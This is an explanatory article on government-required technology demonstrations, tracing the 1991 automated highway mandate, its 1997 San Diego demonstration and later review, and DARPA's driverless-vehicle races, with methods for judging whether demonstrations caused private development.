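# Technology demonstrations required by governments and their effect on later private development

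## What a demonstration mandate is and how its effect can be judged

A demonstration mandate is a law or official order that requires someone to show a new technology working, usually by a set date or to a stated standard. It is one kind of public demonstration programme, a term that covers any government scheme that pays for, judges or stages such demonstrations, whether or not a law requires them. In the United States, Congress, presidents and federal agencies have used mandates or other demonstration programmes for automated highways, driverless vehicles, cargo flights to the International Space Station, fusion power, small nuclear reactors and AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The sponsors usually hope that private firms will adopt the technology afterwards, but it is often hard to tell whether the firms that did so would have adopted it anyway.

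The word "demonstration" has no single definition. *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (Glennan, Hederman and colleagues, 1978), a study by the research institute RAND for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, defines it as a project that operates an innovation at or near full scale in a realistic environment, either to help form national policy or to promote the innovation's use. Running an aircraft engine in a test cell falls outside this definition because it tests one component rather than a working system. The energy sector uses the word more narrowly. The International Energy Agency's *Clean Energy Demonstration Projects Database* describes a demonstration project as typically one of the first few full-size commercial units of a technology in a given market.

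A demonstration mandate requires at least one working example of a technology and leaves other firms free to ignore it. A research grant, by contrast, pays for inquiry, and a grantee who reports honestly that the idea failed has done what the grant required. A government that buys equipment wants the equipment, and any lesson for other buyers is a by-product. A rule that forces adoption, such as a limit on vehicle emissions, binds every firm in a market. *Demonstration Project as a Procedure for Accelerating the Application of New Technology* (1978), a U.S. Department of Energy report by a task force of industrialists, bankers and regulators, argues that within a free market a demonstration makes sense only where a temporary intervention can remove whatever holds private firms back. Where it cannot, the report argues, the government must regulate, subsidise or give up the aim.

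### The forms a mandate takes

Many federal demonstrations began without an order requiring them. Glennan and colleagues cite the Maritime Administration's shipbuilding projects, which were carried out under a general authority to do research, and the nuclear-powered ship *Savannah*, which Congress specifically authorised in a 1956 act. Those laws only permitted the work. Later requirements go further, though some are much more binding than others, and they take four forms.

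The simplest kind of demonstration mandate requires an agency to demonstrate a technology by a set date. In 1991, for example, Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop an automated highway and to have the first road or test track running by 1997. The agency has to produce the demonstration, but it also has a large say in what counts as one.

A second form combines a broad goal with the power to pay prizes. In 2000 Congress set the goal that one-third of US ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, but the goal included no specific test. Congress had also let the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, offer inducement prizes (money promised in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated test), and the prize rules set a course, a distance and a day. Missing the broad goal does not show that the prize races failed. Defense Daily reported in *Army UGVs Must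 Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* that the Army expected to fall well short of the one-third target, and its acquisition chief said the target had proved too expensive and technically difficult.

In a milestone payment scheme, a contract or similar agreement sets a fixed sum that the government pays a firm only after verifying a stated result. NASA used such payments for cargo flights, and the Department of Energy has since used them for fusion. A firm that overspends before reaching a milestone pays the excess itself, in addition to its cost share, the part of the project's cost it has agreed to pay.

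Finally, a president can issue an executive order with a deadline. Such an order needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw it without one. An order of May 2025 directed the Department of Energy to authorise three advanced reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four reactors met that deadline, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026).

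### What a demonstration is for

Glennan and colleagues sort demonstrations by audience. Some inform federal officials who have not yet chosen a policy, and a negative result is useful to them because it can stop a bad policy early. Others are meant for potential adopters and are judged by whether the innovation spreads beyond the original site.

Demonstrations serve different purposes. Some test whether a technology is feasible outside the laboratory. Others narrow the range of likely costs. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, backed the Connecticut Yankee reactor to show the economies of a large plant, about 400 megawatts. A demonstration can also persuade, as when the Maritime Administration invited engineers from the whole industry into a shipyard to watch new production methods at work. It can also supply the facts for a standard, as the Refan project on jet noise did for the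 Federal Aviation Administration. Politicians can use a demonstration as an inexpensive compromise between those who want a large programme and those who want none, or to show concern about a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. A legislature may therefore be satisfied with a demonstration that answers no technical question.

Testing a technology and persuading people to use it place conflicting demands on a demonstration. In 1978, a U.S. Department of Energy task force distinguished "experimental" demonstrations, which investigators run to find out whether something works, from "exemplary" ones, which advocates stage for customers. An experimental demonstration should have low visibility, tight measurement, sceptical managers and the smallest scale that yields the information. An exemplary one needs publicity, full scale and confident managers, and its sponsors should stage it only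 when success is almost certain. A persuasive demonstration may therefore test little, because organisers who already know the result learn almost nothing from it, even if it changes viewers' minds.

In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a diesel train at 100 miles per hour into one of the flasks it used to transport spent nuclear fuel. Discover reports that 1,500 guests watched, that the flask lost 0.26 pounds of pressure out of 100, and that this and related stunts cost about £4 million. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything, as *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) quotes him. The flask survived a violent collision, but IFLScience points out that more conventional tests could have taught engineers most of what the crash did. The crash also tested only one speed and one angle of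 impact.

A mandate encourages the same gap, because those who must comply have reason to choose the narrowest test that satisfies its wording. Deployable Energy's Unity, the third reactor to meet the 2026 deadline, did so in what the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) called a "zero-power fueled criticality demonstration". At zero power, a core sustains a chain reaction while giving off almost no heat. The result confirms the physics of the core, but its cooling, endurance and electricity price still have to be demonstrated.

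Audiences can also misread a real test. At Freeport, Texas, the Interior Department ran a desalination plant whose process still needed development. Engineers improved the process considerably, but each round of work interrupted the plant's operation, and Glennan and colleagues report that potential buyers mistook the interruptions for unreliability. The process did not spread. In Morgantown, West Virginia, by contrast, a federal project built a system of small driverless cars on a track between parts of a university. The U.S. Department of Energy task force observed that once the system ran reliably, it created pressure for more such systems, even though they did not appear to be cost-effective.

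Deadlines make these problems worse. The task force blamed political pressure for five disappointing federal demonstrations, which had largely gone public before the technology was ready. *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* (Baer, Johnson and Merrow, 1976) lists the absence of tight time constraints among the traits of successful projects. This pattern suggests that mandates are risky, but the evidence is weak because politicians may set deadlines for the very projects that are visible and technically immature, which might have struggled on any schedule.

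### From prototype to market

The usual argument for public funding at this stage is that private money is hard to find between a working prototype and a commercial product, a gap known as the valley of death. Hart, in *Across the “Second Valley of Death”*, calls it the second such valley, the first lying between research and prototype. The cost and risk of demonstration projects deter private investors, especially when the technology is large and complex, as the think tank ITIF (2020) notes. A second obstacle is that rivals can copy what the first firm to build a plant of its kind pays to learn, such as which designs fail and how to satisfy the regulator. Competition or price controls may then stop that firm from recovering the expense. Benefits that reach other firms in this way, whether as knowledge or as trained people, are called spillovers. They help the industry but give each firm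 a reason to wait for another to go first.

Firms may also leave a technology unfunded between research and market because the product is not worth buying. Glennan and colleagues take a firm's refusal to pay a substantial share of the cost as a sign that the uncertainties may still be too high, or that the innovation may simply be uneconomic, which no demonstration will fix. Nemet (2023), in *Publicly funded demonstrations*, describes Cohen and Noll's argument in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991) that lobbying and electoral politics bias governments towards projects that overrun their budgets and underperform. In response, Nemet asks whether scale, spillovers and market uncertainty might force a government to choose anyway.

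A demonstration can influence private firms in five ways. The most obvious is by proving that something can be done. The U.S. Department of Energy task force recalled that two consultants separately studied the market for the Xerox 914 copier and concluded that it would fail, because nobody could appreciate its speed without trying it. Proof alone is rarely enough. City staff in Scottsdale, Arizona, designed a truck with hydraulic arms that emptied household bins, and more than 90% of the public approved, but the city had not involved any truck-outfitting firm and could find none to sell the machine.

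A less visible way a demonstration can affect later private development is through the people it trains. Engineers and students who spend two years on a hard public problem take their skills to their next employer, even if no team met the target. Employment records make this one of the easier effects to trace.

A demonstration can also attract capital, because most investors cannot check an engineering claim themselves and may rely on a result that a competent agency has verified. But a demonstration can mislead investors too. Private investors had bad experiences, for example, with Operation Breakthrough, a federal showcase of factory-built housing.

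Demonstrations can also produce shared tests and standards. A common course or benchmark lets buyers compare rival products, and staging a demonstration can expose a gap in the rules. During the first US power-reactor demonstrations, electric utilities found they could not insure themselves against liability for a nuclear accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the damages.

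In the last route, the government becomes the firm's first customer by buying the product or service it has just seen working. The demonstration is then hard to separate from ordinary purchasing, and the firm's later growth may be due more to the purchase contract than to the demonstration.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Claiming that a demonstration caused something means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and estimating it can reduce the number of successes credited to a programme. A U.S. Department of Energy task force reviewed 13 innovations from RAND's case studies and found that the use of seven had spread. On closer review, it credited the government with no more than three of these and judged that another three might have spread with or without federal help. These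 were the opinions of experienced people, not measurements. The count of seven is also open to dispute, because it includes the Scottsdale truck, whose spread Glennan and colleagues, working from the same RAND research, describe as piecemeal and disappointing.

Measuring a demonstration's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose that private investment in a field grew 20% a year before a public demonstration and 30% a year after it, and that it stood at $100 million in the year of the event. Five years later it would be $371 million. At the old rate it would have reached $249 million anyway, so $122 million of the $271 million increase might be due to the demonstration.

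Now add a comparison field, one that drew on similar components and similar investors but had no demonstration. Suppose it also grew 20% a year before the event, and 27% after it, perhaps because computing became cheaper or capital easier to raise. Seven of the ten extra points then look like something that happened to both fields:

(30 − 20) − (27 − 20) = 3 percentage points a year

The first field would have reached $330 million with 27% growth, so the demonstration accounts for about $41 million, roughly a seventh of the growth the enthusiast claimed. If the comparison field had stayed at 20%, all ten percentage points would have been attributed to the demonstration.

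The subtraction is reliable only if the two fields would have followed the same trend without the mandate. Governments tend to pick technologies that already look promising, and development of these may have been about to speed up anyway. Firms may start investing when a mandate is announced, years before the demonstration, which raises the "before" rate and lowers the estimated effect. Spillovers can also lower the estimate, for example when engineers from the demonstration take jobs in the comparison field and speed its growth. The longer the gap between the demonstration and the first product, the more time other causes have to affect the result.

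Few public demonstrations have a usable comparison, so most judgements about their effect rest on weaker evidence. Evidence for an effect falls into three grades.

| Grade | What the evidence consists of | What it would look like in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A measured comparison with similar firms or fields that the programme did not reach, a difference too large to put down to chance, and records that confirm a route of influence | The two fields moved together for years and then parted, and financing records tie the extra investment to the demonstration |
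| Moderate | No adequate comparison, but independent records that follow people, money, designs or tests from the programme into firms, with rival explanations that fit the facts less well | Several new firms hired the demonstration's engineers and used its designs, and cheaper components alone would not explain their timing |
| Weak | Timing alone, or the word of sponsors and participants | Investment rose after the event, and the organisers take the credit |

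Testimony ranks low because almost everyone who gives it has a stake. An agency wants its next budget, and a founder may prefer to credit a sponsor or to claim to have needed no help. A document from the time, such as a loan condition or board minute tying a decision to the demonstration's result, is stronger evidence than a recollection and can raise a case from weak to moderate. The grades measure confidence in a finding rather than the size of the effect, so the evidence that a celebrated demonstration changed very little may be strong, and the evidence for a large effect may be weak.

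## The automated highway that Congress required by 1997

Section 6054(b) of the *Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991*, a law on federal spending for roads and public transport, mandates a demonstration in four sentences. It orders the Secretary of Transportation to develop "an automated highway and vehicle prototype" from which engineers could later develop fully automated systems. It requires research on human factors, meaning how drivers and machines work together, and sets the goal of having a "fully automated roadway or an automated test track in operation by 1997". The system must work with equipment fitted to both new and existing vehicles.

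Congress required the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype but gave it broad discretion. The 1997 date was only a goal, and the department could use a test track instead of a road. Congress set no speed, distance or level of safety for the vehicles to reach. According to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an independent review also called Special Report 253, the department interpreted the clause as requiring a demonstration of a fully automated highway system.

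The same part of the act authorised about $659 million over six years for "intelligent vehicle-highway systems", meaning electronics and communications that make roads safer or less congested. Congress hoped these would be an alternative to building more lanes. It capped the federal share of most projects at 80%. The department gave the automated highway roughly a tenth of its research money in this field.

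Richard Bishop, the electronic engineer who managed the programme for the Federal Highway Administration, recalled the clause's origin decades later in Intertraffic's *Richard Bishop on the path to autonomous driving*. He said the Berlin Wall had just come down, Congress wanted civilian uses for military technology, and someone on a committee added a couple of lines. A 1993 speech reprinted by the Transportation Research Board supports part of his account. In it, the agency's head welcomed the defence contractors working on the first studies and described the programme as a way to convert military technologies to civilian use.

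### The gradual path that the law cut across

General Motors had promoted automated driving since the 1939 World's Fair in New York, where it showed a model of America as it might look in 1960. Cars in the model kept a safe distance by "automatic radio control", as Ferlis (2007) recounts in *The Dream of an Automated Highway*. In the 1950s the company's engineers built test cars, including the Firebird 2, which steered by following a buried cable. In the late 1970s the Department of Transportation paid General Motors to identify the best complete system for use before the end of the century, but the department stopped the funding in 1980.

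During the 1980s carmakers and federal researchers became more interested in smaller steps. A car might first warn a driver who was drifting out of lane, and later brake by itself in an emergency. Adaptive cruise control would slow a car to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. If enough of these devices worked together, full automation might eventually follow. This approach had commercial advantages because a manufacturer could sell each device separately and most needed no special road.

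The 1991 act implied that the country could instead choose a complete system and build it. The department pursued both ideas. Its National Highway Traffic Safety Administration continued to study driver aids, while its Federal Highway Administration started a programme to specify a fully automated highway. The Federal Highway Administration had concentrated on traffic management before the act, and its plan for 1993 opens by citing the congressional mandate. General Motors had already received federal money for the same idea, so the department might have returned to it eventually, but the documents are good evidence that the mandate caused this programme to start when it did.

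### A consortium with two jobs

The department began with a year of preliminary studies in 1993 and 1994. The study teams found no major obstacle. In one group of findings, the possible reduction in crashes on urban interstates ranged from 26% to 85%, which was too wide a range to guide much planning. The teams also concluded that full automation would probably come gradually, starting with collision warnings, a process the programme was trying to shorten.

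In December 1993 the department invited bids from groups of companies, universities and public agencies. It received two, one led by General Motors and one by the engineering company TRW, and chose the General Motors team largely for its range of prominent members. The National Automated Highway System Consortium began work in October 1994 with nine core members:

- General Motors, Delco Electronics and Hughes Electronics, which worked on vehicles and communications
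- Bechtel, Parsons Brinckerhoff and the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans), which knew how to build and run roads
- Lockheed Martin, which integrated systems
- Carnegie Mellon University and the PATH programme at the University of California, Berkeley, which automated the driving

The department asked this group to compare possible systems, choose one and test a prototype within seven years, a much larger task than Congress had set. The Transportation Research Board's online summary of the review attributes the seven-year goal to Congress, but the act contains no such goal, and the full review shows that the department set it. The schedule also required the consortium to stage its 1997 demonstration before it chose which system to recommend.

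The department planned to spend about $20 million a year, with members paying at least 20% of the total cost. At that rate the seven-year programme would have cost at least $175 million. Federal money fell short of the plan in two of the first three years. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, who took part in the programme from Carnegie Mellon, complain in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (1997) that Congress did not fund the research until 1995, but the department still wanted the demonstration in 1997.

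Major decisions needed consensus. A committee of managers from the nine core members, nine representatives of outside associates and a federal official set the programme's direction, budgets and funding for each member. More than 125 organisations joined as associates. The department wanted such a broad membership because carmakers, road agencies and electronics firms would all have to adopt the chosen system. It also told the consortium to build public and industry support for automated highways while judging whether they were practical. The department was the consortium's main funder, its overseer and one of its members.

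### Equipping the car or the road

The main design question was how to divide equipment between the vehicle and the road. At one extreme, each car would drive itself in ordinary traffic using its own sensors. At the other, automated cars would use dedicated lanes behind barriers, guided by equipment in the road and radio messages from other cars. A middle option relied almost entirely on communication between cars.

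The case for dedicated lanes rested on capacity. Thorpe and his colleagues put the maximum for human drivers at about 2,000 vehicles per lane per hour, which at 100 kilometres an hour gives each vehicle an average of 50 metres of road. Automated cars could travel in platoons, lines of vehicles a few metres apart. Suppose that each platoon has eight cars, each five metres long, with gaps of 6.5 metres inside the platoon and 60 metres between one platoon and the next:

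(8 × 5 + 7 × 6.5 + 60) ÷ 8 ≈ 18.2 metres of lane per car

100,000 ÷ 18.2 ≈ 5,500 cars an hour

That is nearly three times the figure for human drivers. Short gaps can also make collisions less severe. If a car in a platoon suddenly brakes, the one behind hits it almost at once, before their speeds differ much. In the consortium's simulations, platoons had more collisions than other cooperating automated cars at most traffic levels, but fewer high-speed collisions.

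In the consortium's models, platoons on dedicated lanes carried between 2,300 and 11,000 vehicles per hour, compared with 2,200 for human drivers. Automated cars mixed with ordinary traffic offered little or no gain. The models left out trucks, as well as entrances and exits along the route, where merging would disrupt the flow.

State and local officials doubted that they could pay for dedicated lanes or persuade voters to accept them, and few agencies wanted to build them. The consortium's own modelling gave it grounds to drop the mixed-traffic option, which needed no new lanes but seemed to bring few benefits. It was reluctant to do so because of the officials' objections to dedicated lanes, the option with large benefits.

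Bishop gave the public a more optimistic account of the costs. In 1997 he told Government Technology, for *Where the Research Meets the Road*, that equipping a mile of highway would cost less than $10,000, compared with $1 million to $100 million for building a new mile. The lower figure covers only equipment. Two months before the demonstration, the consortium had estimated that building dedicated lanes in cities would cost about as much as building car-pool lanes, although automated traffic might need fewer lanes.

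### Four days on Interstate 15

From 7 to 10 August 1997 the consortium ran its vehicles on 7.6 miles of car-pool lanes on Interstate 15 near San Diego. Concrete barriers separated these lanes from the rest of the highway, and the organisers closed them to other traffic. More than 20 automated vehicles took part, in seven displays.

| Organiser | What it ran |
|---|---|
| PATH, with General Motors, Delco and Hughes | Eight Buick LeSabres in a platoon, steering by magnets in the road |
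| Carnegie Mellon and Houston's transit authority | Two automated cars, two automated city buses and a partly automated minivan, steering by camera |
| Toyota | Vehicles that combined driver warnings and adaptive cruise control into full automation |
| Honda | Cars that switched between cameras and road magnets |
| Ohio State University | Two cars that followed a radar-reflective strip and performed passing manoeuvres |
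| Lockheed Martin | An inspection system that checked the accuracy of the magnets |
| Eaton Vorad | A heavy truck with radar for cruise control and driver warnings |

The most dramatic demonstration was a platoon of eight Buicks. Workers had set magnets in holes drilled every 1.4 metres along the road, and sensors under each car's bumpers measured its position over them. The lead car sent its speed and other data to the rest by radio 50 times a second. All eight cars pulled away from a standstill under computer control and reached about 65 miles per hour with 6.5 metres between them. During the run, the other cars opened a gap for the second car, which moved into the right-hand lane. The platoon closed up, and the car dropped back and rejoined at the rear.

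Carnegie Mellon's cars needed no magnets because a camera behind the mirror detected lane dots, pavement joints and the edge of the shoulder. Radar and laser sensors detected other vehicles. A driver started the system by pressing the cruise-control button and then let go of the wheel. When the minivan came up fast from behind, the car checked that the next lane was clear and moved over. Later it steered around an orange plastic barrel and radioed the barrel's location to the vehicles behind, which changed lanes before their own sensors had detected it.

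Much of the demonstration was staged. Thorpe and his colleagues acknowledge that the organisers arranged the traffic to make lane changes easy. The cars simulated an order from a traffic control centre because no such centre existed. In the final display, a car stopped at a blocked lane while a computer simulated traffic in the lane beside it. The platoon demonstrated no obstacle detection because its designers assumed that barriers and vehicle inspections would keep the lane clear. No vehicle had to deal with unpredictable human drivers or merge from a busy ramp.

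The demonstration also provided little information about safety. Ferlis, in the Federal Highway Administration's magazine, says that the vehicles ran "flawlessly" for four days. Including rehearsals and press days, they covered 15,000 vehicle miles on the interstate, according to a consortium presentation recorded in Bishop (1997), *First International Workshop on Vehicle-Highway Automation*. Judging by the national figures for accidents, deaths and deaths per mile, American drivers at the time had roughly one accident every 360,000 miles, so an ordinary driver would probably have covered 15,000 miles without a crash.

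In a less public project at Westrack, a pavement-testing site in Nevada, driverless trucks following a buried cable had already covered more than 800,000 kilometres around an oval, according to Thorpe and his colleagues. On a literal reading of the requirement, Westrack was already an automated test track in operation by 1997. It had also revealed problems that the four-day San Diego event could not. Small errors in laying the cable made the trucks sway in the same place on each lap until they wore grooves in the pavement. The San Diego event let visitors ride in an automated car at highway speed, and about 2,000 people took rides there or at a smaller course nearby. Jim Rillings, the consortium's manager, told The Independent that the experience was exciting for about 15 seconds and then became "really dull".

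### The review's verdict and the participants' answer

The department had asked for an outside review while reconsidering the programme. The review committee, made up of engineers and transport specialists, first met at the San Diego event and published its findings in 1998. It concluded that the demonstration had fulfilled the mandate. That reading is generous, because the act called for a prototype from which later systems could be developed, and the committee noted that the San Diego vehicles were not prototypes of an automated highway system.

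The committee criticized the event mainly because the consortium had designed it "to display, rather than assess" what automated highways could do. It was what a Department of Energy task force had called, in 1978, an exemplary demonstration, meant to win over an audience, at a stage when the basic choices still required experiments. The event took up about 15% of the consortium's spending over three years and a larger share of its attention in 1997. The committee found that this work took effort away from studying the technical, social and institutional problems that the choice of a system depended on.

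A deeper problem was that the consortium had to both promote and evaluate automated highways. The committee found signs that promotion had affected the evaluation. The consortium reported that experts at a workshop had expected automated highways to have minimal effects on land use, but the draft report on the workshop recorded no such consensus. The consortium also concluded that many of the legal and environmental questions resembled those that ordinary roads already raise. The committee called this conclusion highly conjectural and, after examining the consortium's workshops, could not see how the consortium had reached it. Elsewhere, the committee noted that automated controls could fundamentally alter liability, because the system's design and operation would affect safety more directly. The committee wrote that the consortium tended throughout its work to emphasise findings that favoured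 early deployment.

The human-factors research that Congress had specifically required also fared badly. The department paid Honeywell for a three-year study, but most of it was finished before the consortium started, and the designs then changed. The consortium gave the subject little further attention. Years later the Federal Highway Administration was still funding research on how to keep drivers alert enough to intervene when a car controls its own speed and steering.

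The consensus rule made these problems hard to correct. Members had fixed places and budgets agreed in advance, so a change of direction threatened somebody's share. The department was itself a member, so it could not easily act as a detached critic. The committee contrasted this with a federal partnership on fuel-efficient cars, which had benefited from regular outside reviews. But it doubted that a better structure would have saved the programme, because it thought no group could have chosen a national system in seven years.

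The review has limits. The Federal Highway Administration paid for it, the department decided to end the consortium's funding before the committee had finished, and the committee did not examine individual research projects. Even so, its evidence of bias is more persuasive than a general complaint about optimism would be, because it comes largely from comparing the consortium's conclusions with the consortium's own records.

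Participants thought the review undervalued the programme's effect on people's views of automated driving. Bishop argues that it changed their minds by showing that the technology "wasn't just something in science fiction books". At the 1997 workshop, an official from Houston's transit authority said the results had far exceeded his expectations. Ferlis reports that almost everyone who experienced the technology became more confident in it. Most of this testimony comes from organisers and sponsors, but riding in a self-steering car plausibly persuades people more than reading a report does.

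The demonstration raised confidence in automated highways but did not necessarily improve forecasts. At the same workshop Bishop called fully automated vehicles in a designated lane by 2005 a definite possibility, and said he would not have thought so before the demonstration. In 2007 Ferlis said supporters expected automated highways to solve transport problems between 2030 and 2060. The event had shown that cars could follow one another closely on an empty road, but the obstacles to opening a lane for automated vehicles included money, liability and local politics.

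Thorpe and his colleagues defend the programme on different grounds, arguing that it was right to develop several approaches because regions differ. Platoons might suit the crowded freeways around Berkeley, whereas independent cars that prevent accidents would be more useful in western Pennsylvania, where few roads are congested. By late 1997 Rillings also expected a "basket of options" from which regions could choose. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it weakens the case for the department's original plan to pick a single preferred system.

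The committee agreed with the participants that preparing the demonstration had taken thousands of miles of automated driving and a lot of creative engineering, and it wanted independent experts to study the results. It called the consortium "bold and innovative" and did not object to long-term research on automated driving, but it did object to continuing the search for a single system.

### Why the money stopped

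The department began to have doubts in late 1996, while the consortium was still planning the demonstration. In spring 1997 it told the consortium that it wanted to focus more on driver aids that could reach the market within ten years. The administration's new transport bill, sent to Congress that spring, did not explicitly continue the consortium's funding. In December the department announced that it would withdraw all support by the end of September 1998.

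It gave two reasons: its priorities had changed, and money was short because the 1991 act had expired and Congress had passed only a temporary extension. Its new priority was safety, and automated highways were a poor fit because urban interstates, the most likely place for them, carried nearly 15% of the country's traffic but had only 5% of its fatal crashes. Bishop's account is compatible with this but puts more emphasis on politics. He recalls that a long-term, futuristic programme could not survive budget pressure in Washington.

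The demonstration's quality probably did not decide the programme's fate. The department had changed course before the first public ride, and it did not change back after a technically smooth event. The mandate may have protected the programme for a time, since the department had to produce something by 1997, but the law set no later deadline to keep the work going.

The consortium tried to adapt by postponing the choice of a national system and proposing early uses such as automated snowplows, express buses and truck convoys. But its members, budgets and decision rules suited the original task, and most of its staff were busy preparing for the San Diego demonstration. Its work ended in spring 1998.

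### What carried over into later products

The department's next programme, the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, concentrated on systems that warn drivers or briefly take control to prevent a crash. It planned to work with carmakers on collision warnings, blind-spot sensors and adaptive cruise control. Ferlis describes how its safety systems contributed to a later federal effort to let vehicles communicate with one another and with roadside equipment. The initiative replaced the automated highway programme, but it grew mainly out of research on driver aids that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had started before the 1991 act, so the order of the two programmes is weak evidence that the mandate led to the initiative.

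The evidence is weaker still for adaptive cruise control. A Japanese speaker at the 1997 workshop said it reached the market in his country in 1995, within about a year of the consortium starting work. Eaton Vorad was already selling the kind of radar that Carnegie Mellon fitted to its buses. A Caltrans official told Government Technology that the equipment at San Diego was mostly "off-the-shelf stuff" in new combinations. In these cases the demonstration used commercial technology, and there is no record that it helped create that technology. The demonstration may have encouraged some firms to move faster, but nobody has compared their plans before and after it.

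A more closely connected product was Carnegie Mellon's camera-based steering system, which a company called Assistware Technology was already selling when Thorpe and his colleagues described the demonstration. Dean Pomerleau, who co-wrote their paper, had built the system. It went from a participant's laboratory to the market, but the paper does not establish that the federal programme paid for it or brought it to market sooner.

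Truck platooning, in which trucks follow one another closely under partial computer control, resembles the convoys that the consortium proposed in 1997. Europe already had a similar project, Chauffeur, which its sponsors called an electronic towbar. The clearest American link between the programme and truck platooning is Bishop, who left government after the programme closed and later worked with Peloton, a truck-platooning company. He came to Peloton through a professor at Auburn University who knew its chief executive, and he calls the connection serendipity. He brought experience to the industry, but his work with Peloton is not evidence that the company used the consortium's designs.

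Other people and institutions also stayed in the field. Carnegie Mellon later entered teams in DARPA's driverless-vehicle races, and Bishop led his own small team in the 2007 race. Researchers demonstrated automated buses in San Diego in 2003, according to the University of Washington's *Automated & Electrified Highway Systems Research on Design, Development and Implementation Issues*. Carnegie Mellon might well have continued without the mandate, though, because it was already working on automated driving when it joined the consortium.

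California PATH's *National Automated Highway System Consortium Reports Posted Online to Commemorate Tenth Anniversary* (2007) states that most of the consortium's technical reports had never been published. The reports ran to several thousand pages and covered competing designs as well as legal and social questions. The 1998 review had urged the department to have them evaluated and made accessible, but most researchers could not read them until PATH scanned and posted them nearly a decade later. Before then, any influence the consortium had on private firms probably came through people who had taken part or seen the vehicles run.

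Bishop tells one such story. Google co-founder Larry Page supposedly heard about the San Diego demonstration, was fascinated, and remembered it when Google began its driverless-car project. Bishop likes the story but says he has "no idea if it's true".

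## DARPA's driverless-vehicle races and the industry that followed

DARPA held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. No vehicle finished the first race, and five finished the second. Six finished the third, which took place in a mock town with moving traffic. In 2009 Google started a driverless-car project and hired its first engineers from the third race's competitors.

Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won in 2005, later called that race "truly the birth moment of the modern self-driving car". *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025) quotes him and traces the industry's roots partly to a congressional mandate. But Congress never ordered a race, and the engineers who won had been working on the problem for years.

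### What Congress did and what DARPA chose

Section 220 of the U.S. defence act for fiscal year 2001, *Public Law 106–398*, set a goal of making one-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Vehicles driven by remote control would have counted. The section also reserved $100 million for DARPA to spend on joint programmes with the Army, Navy and Air Force to demonstrate unmanned combat vehicles and aircraft, and it required the Secretary of Defense to report a schedule for each demonstration. Congress expected demonstrations but left their form and timing to the department.

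The next section of the same act is much stricter. It ordered the Secretary to demonstrate the Global Hawk surveillance aircraft in a realistic counter-drug mission, beginning by 1 March 2001, and to report the results within 45 days of finishing. This is a full demonstration mandate, and Congress could have written one for ground vehicles.

A separate law let DARPA offer prizes for research and prototypes with military uses. DARPA could award up to $10 million a year, and a senior Pentagon official had to approve any contest worth more than $1 million. The law did not specify a technology. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that it had decided in 2003 to offer prizes for autonomous ground vehicles, after consulting military leaders and reviewing a National Academy of Engineering study of prizes.

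At the time of the first race, DARPA's information sheet *Congressional Mandate* presented the choice of ground vehicles as a response to a mandate and quoted the one-third goal. The two provisions on the sheet set a goal and permit prizes, but neither requires a race. DARPA itself decided to hold the races, which were a public demonstration programme built around an inducement prize.

### What the technology could do in 2002

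The Army planned to meet the one-third goal through Future Combat Systems, a new family of vehicles that it hoped to start fielding by 2010. It asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether unmanned vehicles would be ready in time. The council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) concluded that it was "unclear whether" the technology could keep up with the Army's schedule. The council found no evidence that existing sensors and software could drive a vehicle cross-country at a useful speed in combat, and it found essentially no capability on unstructured roads.

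AFCEA, a military communications association, later summarised this judgement fairly, describing autonomous ground vehicles as beyond the reach of existing technology. Chris Urmson, who led Carnegie Mellon's team in the 2007 race and later worked on Google's cars, makes it sound more final. In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, he recalls that the Council had judged the one-third goal unachievable and advised the department to pursue other strategies. The Council's own recommendations, however, assume that the Army would keep trying. They call for a small, dedicated development team, a programme manager and a concentrated effort on perception, the sensors and software that detect what is around a vehicle.

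Two of the committee's findings help explain why a race might be useful. Researchers had no agreed measures of perception and no procedure for comparing algorithms, so nobody could tell whether the Army was using the best ones. The National Research Council also thought that one Army research programme had made less progress on perception because it emphasised demonstrations so heavily. Reviewers had made a similar complaint about the 1997 automated-highway demonstration. DARPA's races were also public shows, but they put every vehicle on the same unfamiliar course and measured how far and how fast it went.

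### The three races

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | 132 miles of desert in southern Nevada | About 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base |
| Teams that entered | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles that started | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Vehicles that finished | None | Five, four of them within the time limit | Six |
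| Winner | None | Stanford University | Carnegie Mellon University |

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle that could complete its course in under ten hours without human help. The vehicles set off from near Barstow, California, on 13 March. One hit a fence, another went into reverse after reaching some sagebrush, and several did not move at all. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, a converted Hummer, went farthest, covering about seven miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. Nobody won the prize, and DARPA the next day announced a second race, according to DARPA (2014).

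For the 2005 race, DARPA doubled the prize and chose the starters more carefully. Its staff watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams and tested 43 vehicles on a racetrack before picking 23. The rules required vehicles to drive themselves throughout and banned animals from riding in them. Teams could not charge their costs to a government contract, and they could use government resources, such as satellite positioning, only if every other team could too.

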